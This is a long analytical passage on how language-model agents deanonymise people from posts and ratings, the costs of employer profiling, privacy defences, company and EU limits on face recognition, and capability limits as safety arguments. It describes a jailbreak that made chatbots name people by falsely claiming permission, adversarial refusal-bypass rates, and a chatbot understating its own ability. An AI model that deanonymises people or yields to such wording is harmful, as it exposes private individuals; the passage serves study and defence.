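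A unique set of facts identifies a person only when somebody finds the same facts next to a name. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, postcode, sex and date of birth. Many hospital records contained the last three facts and a diagnosis, so anyone with both files could match them and learn a particular voter's diagnosis. The city had 54,805 voters and about 365,000 possible combinations of the three facts, so most voters probably had a combination that no other voter shared.

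Tastes can identify people too. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings was enough to find that person's record in 99% of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Their software gave more weight to films that few people had rated, and accepted a match only if the best candidate scored well above the second best.

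They then compared the Netflix data with public ratings on the film website IMDb. To respect the site's terms, they used only a few dozen IMDb users, and found two of them in the Netflix data. This showed that the method worked on real people, but the sample was too small to estimate how often it would work. One of the two had rated films about politics, religion and gay life on Netflix, and his public IMDb ratings did not reveal his opinions of those films.

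Both methods depended on structured data, meaning tables in which each column holds one kind of fact. Software can compare two dates of birth, or two ratings of the same film, without understanding either. Forum posts have no such columns. A woman might write that she gave up nursing the year her twins were born, while her public CV shows that she left a hospital in 2016. A human reader would see that the post and the CV might describe the same person, but the Netflix software could not compare them.

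### From posts to a name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had language models do this kind of reading. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from a description based on each user's posts, then gave the description to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and decide what to look up next. They asked the agent who the person was and allowed it to decline to answer.

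It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. (These figures add up to 337, and the paper does not explain the missing user.) Researchers in this field summarise such results with two measures:

precision = correct names ÷ all names given = 226 ÷ 251 = 90%

recall = correct names ÷ all the people it could have named = 226 ÷ 338 = 67%

Precision is also called positive predictive value, and recall is also called sensitivity. An agent that named only the one person it was surest of might have 100% precision but only 0.3% recall. An agent that always guessed would have higher recall but would name the wrong person more often. In each of the 25 wrong answers, the agent attributed one person's posts to somebody else.

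The agent did less well on Reddit, a much larger discussion site. It identified 13 of 25 academics there, with a precision of 72%, and 9 of 36 people who had posted about their careers, with a precision of 90%. The researchers think the career posts were harder because many covered general software topics without mentioning an employer or a project.

### From a name to posts

An employer, by contrast, knows the applicant's name and wants to find their posts. In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's Hacker News account among about 89,000, again after removing direct identifiers.

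The method has four stages. A language model first extracts identifying facts from each person's writing. The software then searches for accounts with similar descriptions, and a model compares the most promising candidates with the LinkedIn profile. Finally, the system estimates the confidence of the match and gives an answer only if it is above a chosen threshold. The method relies mainly on the content of the writing. An older field called stylometry identifies writers by their style, such as how often they use common words, and the researchers suggest combining the two approaches.

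The table shows the share of the 987 people whose accounts each method found at three levels of precision.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching adapted from the Netflix study | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search for similar descriptions only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search, then comparison by a language model | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the older method found one person and the full method found about 445, with four or five mistakes. Lowering the required precision to 90% would add about 90 correct matches and 55 wrong ones. A blackmailer might prefer the stricter setting, since a threat sent to the wrong person is useless, but an employer with plenty of applicants might accept the extra mistakes.

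The 0.1% figure slightly understates the older method's performance. The method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but it couldn't separate its correct matches from its wrong ones. It was also designed for tables, and here it was applied to facts that a language model had extracted from text.

More candidates made the task harder, as larger galleries do in face recognition, but the effect was modest. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate the trend to 100 million candidates and get 27%, but that pool is more than a thousand times the size of the largest they tested, so the estimate is little better than a guess.

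### How typical the test cases were

All 338 people in the first experiment had linked their accounts to their real names, so they had probably shared details about their work more freely than someone who opens an anonymous account to complain about a boss. The researchers say these profiles were much easier to identify than most. They did not test the agent on truly anonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts because this could have exposed the owners.

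The researchers also tested the agent on people who had been promised some privacy. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent examined the interviews with the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers checked these names by hand and judged nine correct, though they could not be certain. That is 27% of the 33, well below the 67% on Hacker News. Scientists are also probably easier to find than most people, because they publish descriptions of their work.

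Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figure may be too high, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common on ordinary accounts. Even if they are right, precision would fall along with recall. If the agent had faced 338 writers who were more cautious, and had named only 50 of them correctly with the same 25 wrong guesses, its precision would have been 67% instead of 90%. An attacker could restore the precision by raising the threshold, but would then identify even fewer people.

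People who have written more are much easier to identify. In another test, the researchers treated 9,781 Reddit users' comments in a general film forum and their comments in smaller film forums as if they came from different people. The software used only their opinions about films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

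The models may also have seen some of these posts during training and memorized who wrote them. The researchers can't rule this out, but giving the models more time to reason improved the results, which memorization alone would not explain.

### Links that nobody asked for

An expert had to design the Netflix attack in 2008. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that received only general instructions in plain English. The agents had to find one user's record in a sample of 1,000 Netflix users, given a few of that user's ratings with some of the stars and dates altered. In the hardest version, with only two ratings, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time. The classical method did so 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% when it allowed larger errors in the dates.

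An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored only 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. With four ratings, the GPT-5 agent scored 94.8% and the Claude 4.5 agent scored 97.3%, while the classical method scored at most 91.8%. With eight ratings, all the methods scored at least 97%, so the language models helped mainly when there was little information. The test used far fewer candidates than the 480,189 in the original data. The skill required had changed most, because anyone who can describe the task can now attempt it.

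Ko and colleagues also gave agents search histories that the internet company AOL had published without names in 2006. They chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access made 10 identifications that the researchers could confirm from public evidence, linking searches about illness, debt or family trouble to named people.

In other tests, agents identified people during tasks that had nothing to do with identity. The researchers invented pairs of small tables that had exactly one person in common, listed under an identifier in one table and anonymously in the other. A user might ask, for example, whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the person they shared in about 77% of these cases, and GPT-5 did in about 13%. When the user explicitly asked for a match, both models did so at least 85%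 of the time on average.

Each table had only ten rows, so the overlap was much easier to notice than it would be in a company's real files. But the result matters for hiring, because a manager who asks an agent only to summarise an applicant's background might also receive a link between the applicant and an anonymous account, and she can't easily forget it.

### What it costs to screen 10,000 applicants

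In Lermen and colleagues' first experiment, the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. At that price, an employer could screen 10,000 applicants for $10,000 to $40,000. If it hired 500 of them, the screening would cost $20 to $80 per hire.

That estimate has a weakness, because the $1 to $4 was the cost of finding a name from posts, and the employer needs to find posts from a name. The researchers give no cost per person for that search. It might cost less if the employer searched a single site whose accounts it had already summarised, and more if it searched dozens of sites.

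Some of the same researchers have since measured what it costs to investigate a person whose name is known. For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), volunteers agreed to let an agent investigate them using only sources that anyone can query online. The agent matched professional investigators on questions about family, relationships and location at one eighteenth of the cost. A Chinese press report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), gives the details. Three investigators spent about four hours on each case and answered 55% of 88 questions about seven volunteers, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70.

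The agent also wrote long dossiers on about 140 people for around $100 each. The volunteers estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce something comparable. The next table shows these figures multiplied by 10,000.

| Work done on each person | Cost per person | Cost for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent links posts to a name | $1–$4 | $10,000–$40,000 |
| Agent answers questions as well as an investigator | $16 | $160,000 |
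| Agent writes a dossier | $100 | $1 million |
| Investigator answers the questions | $284 | $2.8 million |
| Investigator writes a comparable dossier | $2,200 | $22 million |

The test was small, with only seven volunteers, and the investigators could not use offline methods they might normally use, such as knocking on doors. But the measured cost gap is large, and the agent would still be much cheaper if the true ratio were only five to one. Few employers would spend $2.8 million investigating people they mostly won't hire, but many large ones could afford $40,000.

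### A rule that becomes affordable

This makes it practical for an employer to apply a discriminatory rule such as "if the applicant has written about having depression, reject". People often discuss depression under a made-up name so that employers won't find out. American law would usually forbid the rule, but an applicant who gets a standard rejection letter has no way to tell that anyone read her posts.

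The rule would work badly for most kinds of job, because many applicants have no anonymous account on any given site. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have one, and the software correctly identifies 451 of their accounts and makes five mistakes, as the 99% setting would. If it also matches 1% of the other 9,000 applicants to a stranger's account, it makes 90 more mistakes, and precision falls from 99% to about 83%. If one account in 20 mentions depression, the employer rejects about 27 people, around five of them because of something a stranger wrote.

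At the prices above, each of those rejections would cost the employer about $370 to $1,500. An employer that pays for its workers' health care might consider that worthwhile. Once it has linked the accounts, it can also search them for trade union activity, religion or plans to have a baby at almost no extra cost.

Lermen and colleagues expect attackers to achieve higher precision. They split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later halves, and estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, software could find 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision. That precision would require fewer than about one false match for every million people without a matching account. The test included only 5,000 such people, far too few to establish a rate that low.

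According to 爱范儿, the 89 volunteers who read their dossiers rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, but 97% found at least one error. One dossier listed a cat as the volunteer's sister because its family had opened a Facebook account for it. Another contained a false claim that a participant had exaggerated their achievements, which the participant said could ruin a career. A recruiter with a hundred dossiers to read probably wouldn't check the claim, and the many correct facts around it would make it more believable.

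### Which defences help

In a plain-language account of the first study, also titled *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen considers restricting access to data the most effective short-term defence. Lermen advises websites to limit how fast anyone can download users' posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These restrictions make it more expensive to search for many people at once, and that expense used to protect people. The restrictions don't protect posts that somebody has already copied, and the study's own Reddit comments came from a publicly available archive.

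AI companies could also monitor how customers use their models. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because summarising and comparing profiles looks much like ordinary use. Companies also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues nevertheless want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as serious misuse and to test for it before releasing a model, as they do for hacking. In that study, 42% of participants thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help.

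Instructions to protect privacy can prevent a model from identifying people by accident. When Ko and colleagues added such instructions, Claude 4.5 identified people during ordinary tasks in 7% of cases instead of 77%, and its score for completing the tasks fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked the model to find a particular person, the instructions reduced its success at identifying the person from 98% to 3%, but its score for the whole task fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it also declined legitimate parts of the work. These instructions help a company that doesn't want its software to identify people, but an employer that does want that can leave them out.

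Organisations have traditionally altered data or made it less precise before publishing it. In Sweeney's example, a hospital could replace the full date of birth with the year, so that several patients share each combination of details. This works poorly when a record contains hundreds of facts, as a film history does, because almost any handful of them can be unique to one person. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that adding enough noise to hide Netflix's subscribers would also have made the ratings useless for the contest. Language models can rewrite prose to remove identifying details. Lermen and colleagues consider this a better-targeted defence, although some clues remain.

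Planting false clues seems to achieve little. 爱范儿 describes a volunteer who changed a birth year and home town online and thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper. The agent detected that the person was deliberately trying to mislead it. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, using up about 5% more of the agent's budget.

The remaining option is for writers to reveal less. Lermen suggests that if a team of clever investigators could identify you from your posts, you should assume an AI agent could too. In the film test, people who had discussed only one film in both places were rarely identified, which supports revealing less. But the details that identify a writer are often the reason for posting. A nurse who asks how to manage diabetes on night shifts has to mention both the diabetes and the shifts, or the answers will be of little use to her.

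## Perception that companies withheld or the law forbade

People can't hide their faces as easily as they can limit what they reveal in their posts. Some companies have withheld part of what their software can do with faces, and the European Union has banned some uses of such software. Some of these measures are capability limits, which leave a system unable to perceive a feature. Others are use restrictions, like the German rule for cars, and leave the ability in place. Companies tend to say their software "can't" do something in both cases, so telling which one they mean often requires a test.

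### Google's gender labels

In February 2020, Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in Cloud Vision, a service that lists what is in a customer's pictures. According to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, Google said that gender "cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the labels conflicted with its principle of avoiding unfair bias.

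The same article describes a University of Colorado study of similar services from Amazon, Microsoft and others. The services correctly classified more than 95% of cisgender men and women (people whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth). But they labelled 38% of trans men as women and misclassified everyone who identified as neither a man nor a woman. Google's explanation was too sweeping, since appearance is a good proxy for most people's gender. It is a bad proxy for a minority, though, and a high average accuracy hides the errors made about them.

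The change limited what customers could get from one service. The pictures still contained the same information, and a customer who wanted the labels could train a classifier or buy one elsewhere. Amazon's competing service continued to estimate gender, age range and emotion from faces.

### Facebook's billion faceprints

Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021. More than a third of its daily users had opted in, and the system suggested their names when they appeared in other people's photographs. *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (Pesenti, 2021) announced that the company would delete the faceprints of more than a billion people, citing growing public concern and the lack of clear rules. It does not mention that earlier that year a judge had approved a $650 million settlement of a lawsuit over the same system, brought under an Illinois law on biometric data.

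Deleting the faceprints limited what Facebook could do, because face recognition can't identify anyone without stored faceprints to compare against. But Facebook still had the photographs, many of them tagged with names, and could have computed new faceprints from them. Pesenti also wrote that the company would keep working on the technology and named account recovery and fraud prevention among the acceptable uses.

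Meta began testing face recognition again in October 2024, less than three years after its 2021 announcement, to detect scam adverts that used celebrities' faces and to help people regain access to their accounts. These uses were consistent with the announcement. The dormant NameTag code in Meta's 2026 app is harder to reconcile with its promise to move away from "broad identification".

Facebook's shutdown of face recognition made its automatic photo descriptions less useful to blind users. The descriptions had named people in about 4% of photographs. After the shutdown, a blind user could still learn that a photograph showed three people, but not that one of them was an old school friend.

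Amazon instead barred police from using its face recognition software in 2020 and extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021, as The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition* reports. The software stayed the same, and other customers could keep using it.

### Microsoft's retired classifiers

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers tools that inferred emotion, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup from faces. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

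Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* gives two reasons for withholding some facial analysis features. First, emotion recognition may not work, since experts disagree on what an emotion is and the link between expressions and feelings varies across regions and groups. Second, customers could use inferences about sensitive attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. A better classifier would weaken the first reason but make the second more pressing.

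Microsoft's customers lost the tools, but the company kept using them in its own products, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. It also went on selling face recognition to customers it had approved. Microsoft's *Limited Access features* says the face service is open only to managed customers and partners, and that identifying people requires registration.

Some of the retired features have since returned in another product, Azure Content Understanding. Customers write down what they want to know about a picture, and a language model fills in the answers. Microsoft's documentation includes example questions about facial hair, whether a person is smiling or frowning, and the names of celebrities, but none about age, gender or emotion.

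By default, the new service blurs faces before the model receives the picture, and customers must ask Microsoft for permission to switch the blurring off. Blurring is a stronger limit than an instruction to ignore faces, because no prompt can make a model describe a face it never received. The model might still guess who someone is from a uniform or a caption. Once Microsoft approves, the customer can turn off the blurring by changing one setting.

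### Chatbots that refuse to name people

OpenAI's tests before release showed that its first widely available model for analysing pictures could recognise people. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes tests of how well the model identified celebrities, politicians and OpenAI's own employees, and how well it recognised race, gender and age. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse such requests, as well as questions that a picture can't answer, such as what personality type someone has.

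After this training, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person, and its accuracy at identifying people fell to 0%. A model that refuses to answer scores 0% whatever its ability, so the second figure doesn't show whether the model could recognise people. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reports that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people whose pictures were common in its training data, such as OpenAI's chief executive, but not people with few pictures online. The training therefore restricted the use of an ability that covered famous people but not most private people.

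Anthropic has told developers in its documentation that Claude "cannot be used to identify" people in images and will refuse requests to do so. Its models can otherwise analyse pictures in detail, and Anthropic's *Vision* lists image support for models up to Claude Fable 5.2.

An experiment in 2025 showed that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused to identify people because of restrictions on use. Both declined to name Barack Obama in a campaign photograph, while models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba named him at once. When new instructions claimed that permission had been granted and dictated the opening words of the answer, both models named him too. They also named all four actors on a film poster that was probably too recent to be in their training data, although Claude mixed up the order of two of them. The cast had been public for a year, so the models may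 have relied partly on the film's title.

Neither model named an ordinary man from his profile photograph, even under the new instructions. But Claude volunteered that he was "a young man", an estimate of both his sex and his age. Microsoft had retired tools for making those estimates three years earlier. Claude had also said at first that it could not identify the actors on the poster from their appearance. A user who believed this would have underestimated what the software could do.

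The experiment used only a few pictures, so it can't show how often the restriction fails. OpenAI published larger tests in the April 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, which compares ordinary requests with adversarial ones worded to get around the refusal. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Request | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a person, ordinary wording | 100% | 100% | 100% |
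| Name a person, adversarial wording | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| Make an unsupported inference, ordinary wording | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Make an unsupported inference, adversarial wording | 82% | 81% | 92% |

The restriction works well against a curious user but less well against a determined one, because repeated attempts improve the odds, as they do with age checks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past o3's refusal, at least one of 14 attempts would succeed about half the time. The model might still give a wrong name, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it on other photographs.

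Newer models may be harder to trick. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists adversarial requests much better than its predecessor. However, one of the main tests used a fixed set of attacks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, and the card's vision section gives no separate score for naming people. The card is therefore weak evidence about whether Astra would still name a celebrity after some persuasion.

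### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

OpenAI also restricts perception through its terms for customers. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them or identifying people in public places in real time. They also forbid inferring sensitive attributes from biometric data, and inferring emotions at work or in education unless necessary for medical or safety reasons.

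The policies don't specifically ban asking who a celebrity in a photograph is. They focus on databases, live surveillance and profiling, which can do far more damage than telling someone that a picture shows a former president. OpenAI can grant partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its rules, and gives national security and law enforcement as examples. The same model could therefore refuse a request from a member of the public but carry it out for an approved agency.

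Several of these rules, including the medical and safety exception, closely follow European law. On 29 January 2025, four days before the EU's bans took effect, OpenAI updated its policies to clarify what applicable laws prohibit. Its current policies apply to customers everywhere, so they may contractually bar an American employer from using ChatGPT to read workers' emotions even where local law allows it.

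### The EU's bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The table lists the four bans that most directly concern perception.

| Practice | What the Act bans | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric categorisation | Using data such as faces or voices to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data; some sorting of such data by police |
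| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Live face recognition | Police use in publicly accessible places | Searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Face databases | Building them by untargeted collection of pictures from the internet or security cameras | None |

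Police can use one of the exceptions for live face recognition only if a national law permits it and a court or independent authority approves each use. In an emergency they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk and regulates separately. It also does not cover shops, although data protection law does.

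The ban on biometric categorisation omits age, sex, health and disability, which are among the characteristics that matter most in earlier cases. An employer who estimated applicants' ages from photographs would have to consider equality and data protection law, but probably not Article 5.

Three of the bans forbid selling a system for the banned purpose as well as using it. This makes them more like limits on capability, because an employer can't easily use a product that nobody may sell. The ban on live face recognition covers only use, so a company may still sell the system and police may own it.

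### How the Commission interprets the bans

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on Article 5 in February 2025. Under them, concluding that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but noting that the person is smiling does not. By this standard, the smile description in Microsoft's newer product would be allowed at work, as long as nobody used it to infer a mood.

The workplace ban extends to recruitment, so an employer may not use AI to infer a candidate's emotions in a video interview. A call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice, but the ban does not stop it from tracking customers' emotions. Fatigue and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, so the ban does not cover systems that detect sleepy drivers. The safety exception is narrow and does not allow an employer to monitor stress in general.

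The ban does not cover software that infers emotions from written text alone, because ordinary text is not biometric data. A manager could therefore use a language model to look for signs of frustration in employees' emails without breaking this particular rule.

The exception for labelling data lets a company sort training images by ethnic group to make sure each group is represented. Developers need these labels to correct biased software, just as carmakers need to label children in their test images.

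Chatbots are a difficult case because they can infer many things that nobody designed them to infer. Under the guidelines, suppliers of these general systems should build in safeguards against foreseeable banned uses and exclude those uses in their contracts. OpenAI's help page *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* accordingly restates the bans for customers.

In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition outside work and education. They left the existing bans on perception in force. They also agreed to ban AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent, a new rule about output rather than perception.

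### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The penalties took effect in August 2025, but many countries were late in naming the authorities to impose them. No major fine under Article 5 is publicly known, so there is little evidence yet of how well the bans work. Some companies may have dropped planned products because of the bans, but there would be no public record of this.

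Regulators have been more active under the older GDPR. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about €700,000, for using software to analyse customers' emotions in recorded phone calls. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face database from pictures on the internet. Clearview, an American company, argued that EU law did not apply to it, and even a large fine has little effect on a company that has no office or customers in Europe and refuses to pay.

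### Consent in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to inform people and get their written consent before it collects a fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry. It does not ban any particular inference. An employer in Illinois could scan workers' faces for signs of emotion if the workers agreed in writing, but consent would not make the same practice legal in the EU.

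The Illinois law has been much more effective at making companies pay, because individuals can sue. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and since a 2019 court ruling they don't have to show any further harm. In the Facebook case, about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. The threat of such claims can also affect which products companies offer in the state. When Google released a feature in 2018 that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, it left Illinois out.

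The law protects people less well against inferences that don't reveal who they are. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Meta over "face signatures" of people who did not use Facebook, because the signatures could not identify them. A company that estimates a passer-by's age or mood and then deletes the picture could make the same argument. The law also exempts state and local government, so it would not stop a city's police from using face recognition.

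### Critics on both sides

In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for stricter rules, including a ban on all automated recognition of people's features in public places, by companies as well as police. They also wanted to ban most emotion recognition, and biometric sorting by gender as well as ethnicity. The final law allows border guards to use emotion recognition on travellers and police to use it on suspects, although the evidence that it works is no better in those settings than in offices.

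Critics also object that the line between live and recorded footage is easy to exploit. In March 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify attendees. Civil rights groups argued that this violated the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on how soon police run the search, although someone deciding whether to attend a march may be just as afraid of being identified the next day.

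Police and their supporters argue that the rules on live face recognition are too strict. London's Metropolitan Police, which EU law does not bind, reported making more than 900 arrests after live face recognition alerts in the year to September 2025. Some of those suspects might have escaped without it. But the total doesn't show how many of those arrests police would have made anyway, or how many people avoided an area because of the cameras.

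Businesses have made a similar complaint about Illinois. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. White Castle, a restaurant chain whose employees used fingerprints to access pay records and computers, estimated it could owe more than $17 billion. The complaint was reasonable, because the penalty was far out of proportion to the harm. In 2024 Illinois limited people to one payment each for repeated scans by the same company.

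Some blind people have the best case against the chatbots' refusals. In 2023 OpenAI tested its vision model with Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired sight, and the test group grew to 16,000 blind and low-vision users. Many asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and their relatives'. OpenAI acknowledged that sighted people get this information by looking around or in a mirror. It decided to let the tool describe faces without naming anyone, and said it hoped to find a way to let blind users identify people too.

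## Whether a limit on perception should count as a safety property

In engineering, a safety property is a feature of a system that rules out some kind of harm, such as a lift's inability to move while its doors are open. Designers try to preserve such features in later versions, but they usually treat a machine's failure to perceive something as a defect and try to fix it. Some of these failures may be worth keeping, however, because Bigman and Gray counted "failing to detect" age or sex as one way for a car to treat people equally.

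### Orders, updates and theft

A use restriction protects people only while whoever controls the system enforces it, and control can change hands. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded each resident's religion for ordinary administrative reasons. The German occupiers used the registers to find Jews. About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, compared with about a quarter in France, where the census did not ask about religion. The registers made the killers' work easier, though historians give several other reasons for the difference.

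A system can't hand over information it doesn't have. In 2016, a US grand jury demanded records about users of the messaging app Signal. Its developers could supply only the times a user had signed up and last connected, because they had kept almost nothing else.

An ability, like stored information, can be stolen and misused. If a car's software estimates pedestrians' ages but has an instruction to ignore the estimates, a thief who copies the software only has to delete that instruction to use them.

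### Arguing that a system is unable to do something

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is too weak to cause one, even if anybody could download it and remove every restriction. In a control argument, the developer claims that measures such as monitoring would prevent a catastrophe, which holds only if nobody steals the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system wouldn't cause a catastrophe even though it could. A capability limit supports an inability argument, while a use restriction has to rely on the other two kinds.

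It can be much easier to verify that a system can't do something than that it will reliably refuse to. An inspector who finds that a device has no camera doesn't need to test whether it will recognise faces. But suppose testers send a chatbot 3,000 cleverly worded requests to identify strangers, and it refuses them all. They can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 such requests. A million requests could still lead it to identify strangers about a thousand times, and attackers may find better wordings than the testers did.

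Software that does receive pictures is harder to check. Clymer and colleagues point out that one success proves a system has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the test didn't bring it out. Their standard argument therefore has several steps. Adapted to a car and the rule "spare the young", it begins with testers listing the ways someone could make the car act on age. They then train the car's network on labelled examples of a stand-in task, such as sorting pictures of pedestrians into children and adults. If the network still fails, the testers must show that this training would have revealed the ability, that later updates won't add it, and that attackers wouldn't do much better than the testers did.

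Under this standard, most cars that have no category for age would not count as unable to perceive it, because their networks could probably learn to do so from labelled examples. Glocker and colleagues found that even a network trained on ordinary photographs could predict race from X-rays once it had a new final layer. The claim that a car cannot perceive age is much stronger when information about age never reaches its software.

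A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this precise. Let *A* be a feature such as age, *X* the raw sensor data, and *Z* whatever the system computes from *X* and keeps. Let *I* measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Then:

*I*(*A*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*)

No later processing of *Z* can reveal more about age than *Z* contains. If a sensor reports only that something has blocked a beam of light, a better model won't find a face in its output. But the inequality covers only what someone can compute from *Z* alone. Record linkage adds information from elsewhere, so someone could identify an employee by comparing the times the beam was blocked with a log of who had used the door.

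Evaluators already give weight to a model's inability to cause harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability arguments as relatively well established and expects early safety cases to depend on them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to its safeguards and training. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

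### Records that are public but hard to gather

American law sometimes protects people from having scattered facts about them brought together. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989, journalists had asked the FBI for a private citizen's rap sheet, a summary of his arrests and convictions. The FBI refused to release it, though much of what it contained was probably in public records somewhere.

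The court held that the man still had a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the sheet. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Justice explains that the justices saw such a sheet as a compilation of information otherwise hard to obtain. Anyone could still search for the entries courthouse by courthouse, but the government did not have to provide them in one place.

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger later developed this idea into a general account of privacy. They argue that information is safer when it is hard to find or understand, because most people won't spend the time or money to do so. They have also called for a ban on face recognition, a technology that removes much of that time and expense.

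The ruling gives only partial support to capability limits. It concerns what a government agency must release, so it doesn't stop a private company from collecting and selling the same entries. Obscurity can also protect people who deserve scrutiny. The journalists wanted the rap sheet because the man's family business had won defence contracts and had alleged links to organised crime. Still, the court accepted that a public fact can do more harm once it is easy to find, and a machine that makes such facts easier to find creates the same problem.

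### When employers can't see a criminal record

Hiding a fact about people can lead others to guess at it. Many US states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, who are more likely to have a record.

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested this by sending about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Some applicants had criminal records, and their names suggested that they were Black or white.

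Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants had received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change, and they received 43% more afterwards. Agan and Starr think employers relied on exaggerated ideas about racial differences in conviction rates.

Suppose an employer calls any applicant it thinks has less than a 20% chance of having a criminal record, and it correctly believes that 10% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants have one. If the application form asks about records and everyone answers truthfully, the employer calls 90 of every 100 white applicants and 70 of every 100 Black applicants. If the form doesn't ask, the missing information makes statistical discrimination worse, because the employer calls all 100 white applicants, including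 the ten with a record, and none of the 100 Black applicants, including the 70 without one.

Other researchers partly disagree. The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* describes a study by Jennifer Doleac that found lower employment among Black and Hispanic men without college degrees after the laws took effect. It also cites work by Shoag and Veuger, who concluded that the laws help low-skilled Black workers but probably harm women. Agan and Starr counted callbacks, so their experiment can't show who got a job, but it gives good evidence of why the racial gap in callbacks grew, because the invented applicants were otherwise alike.

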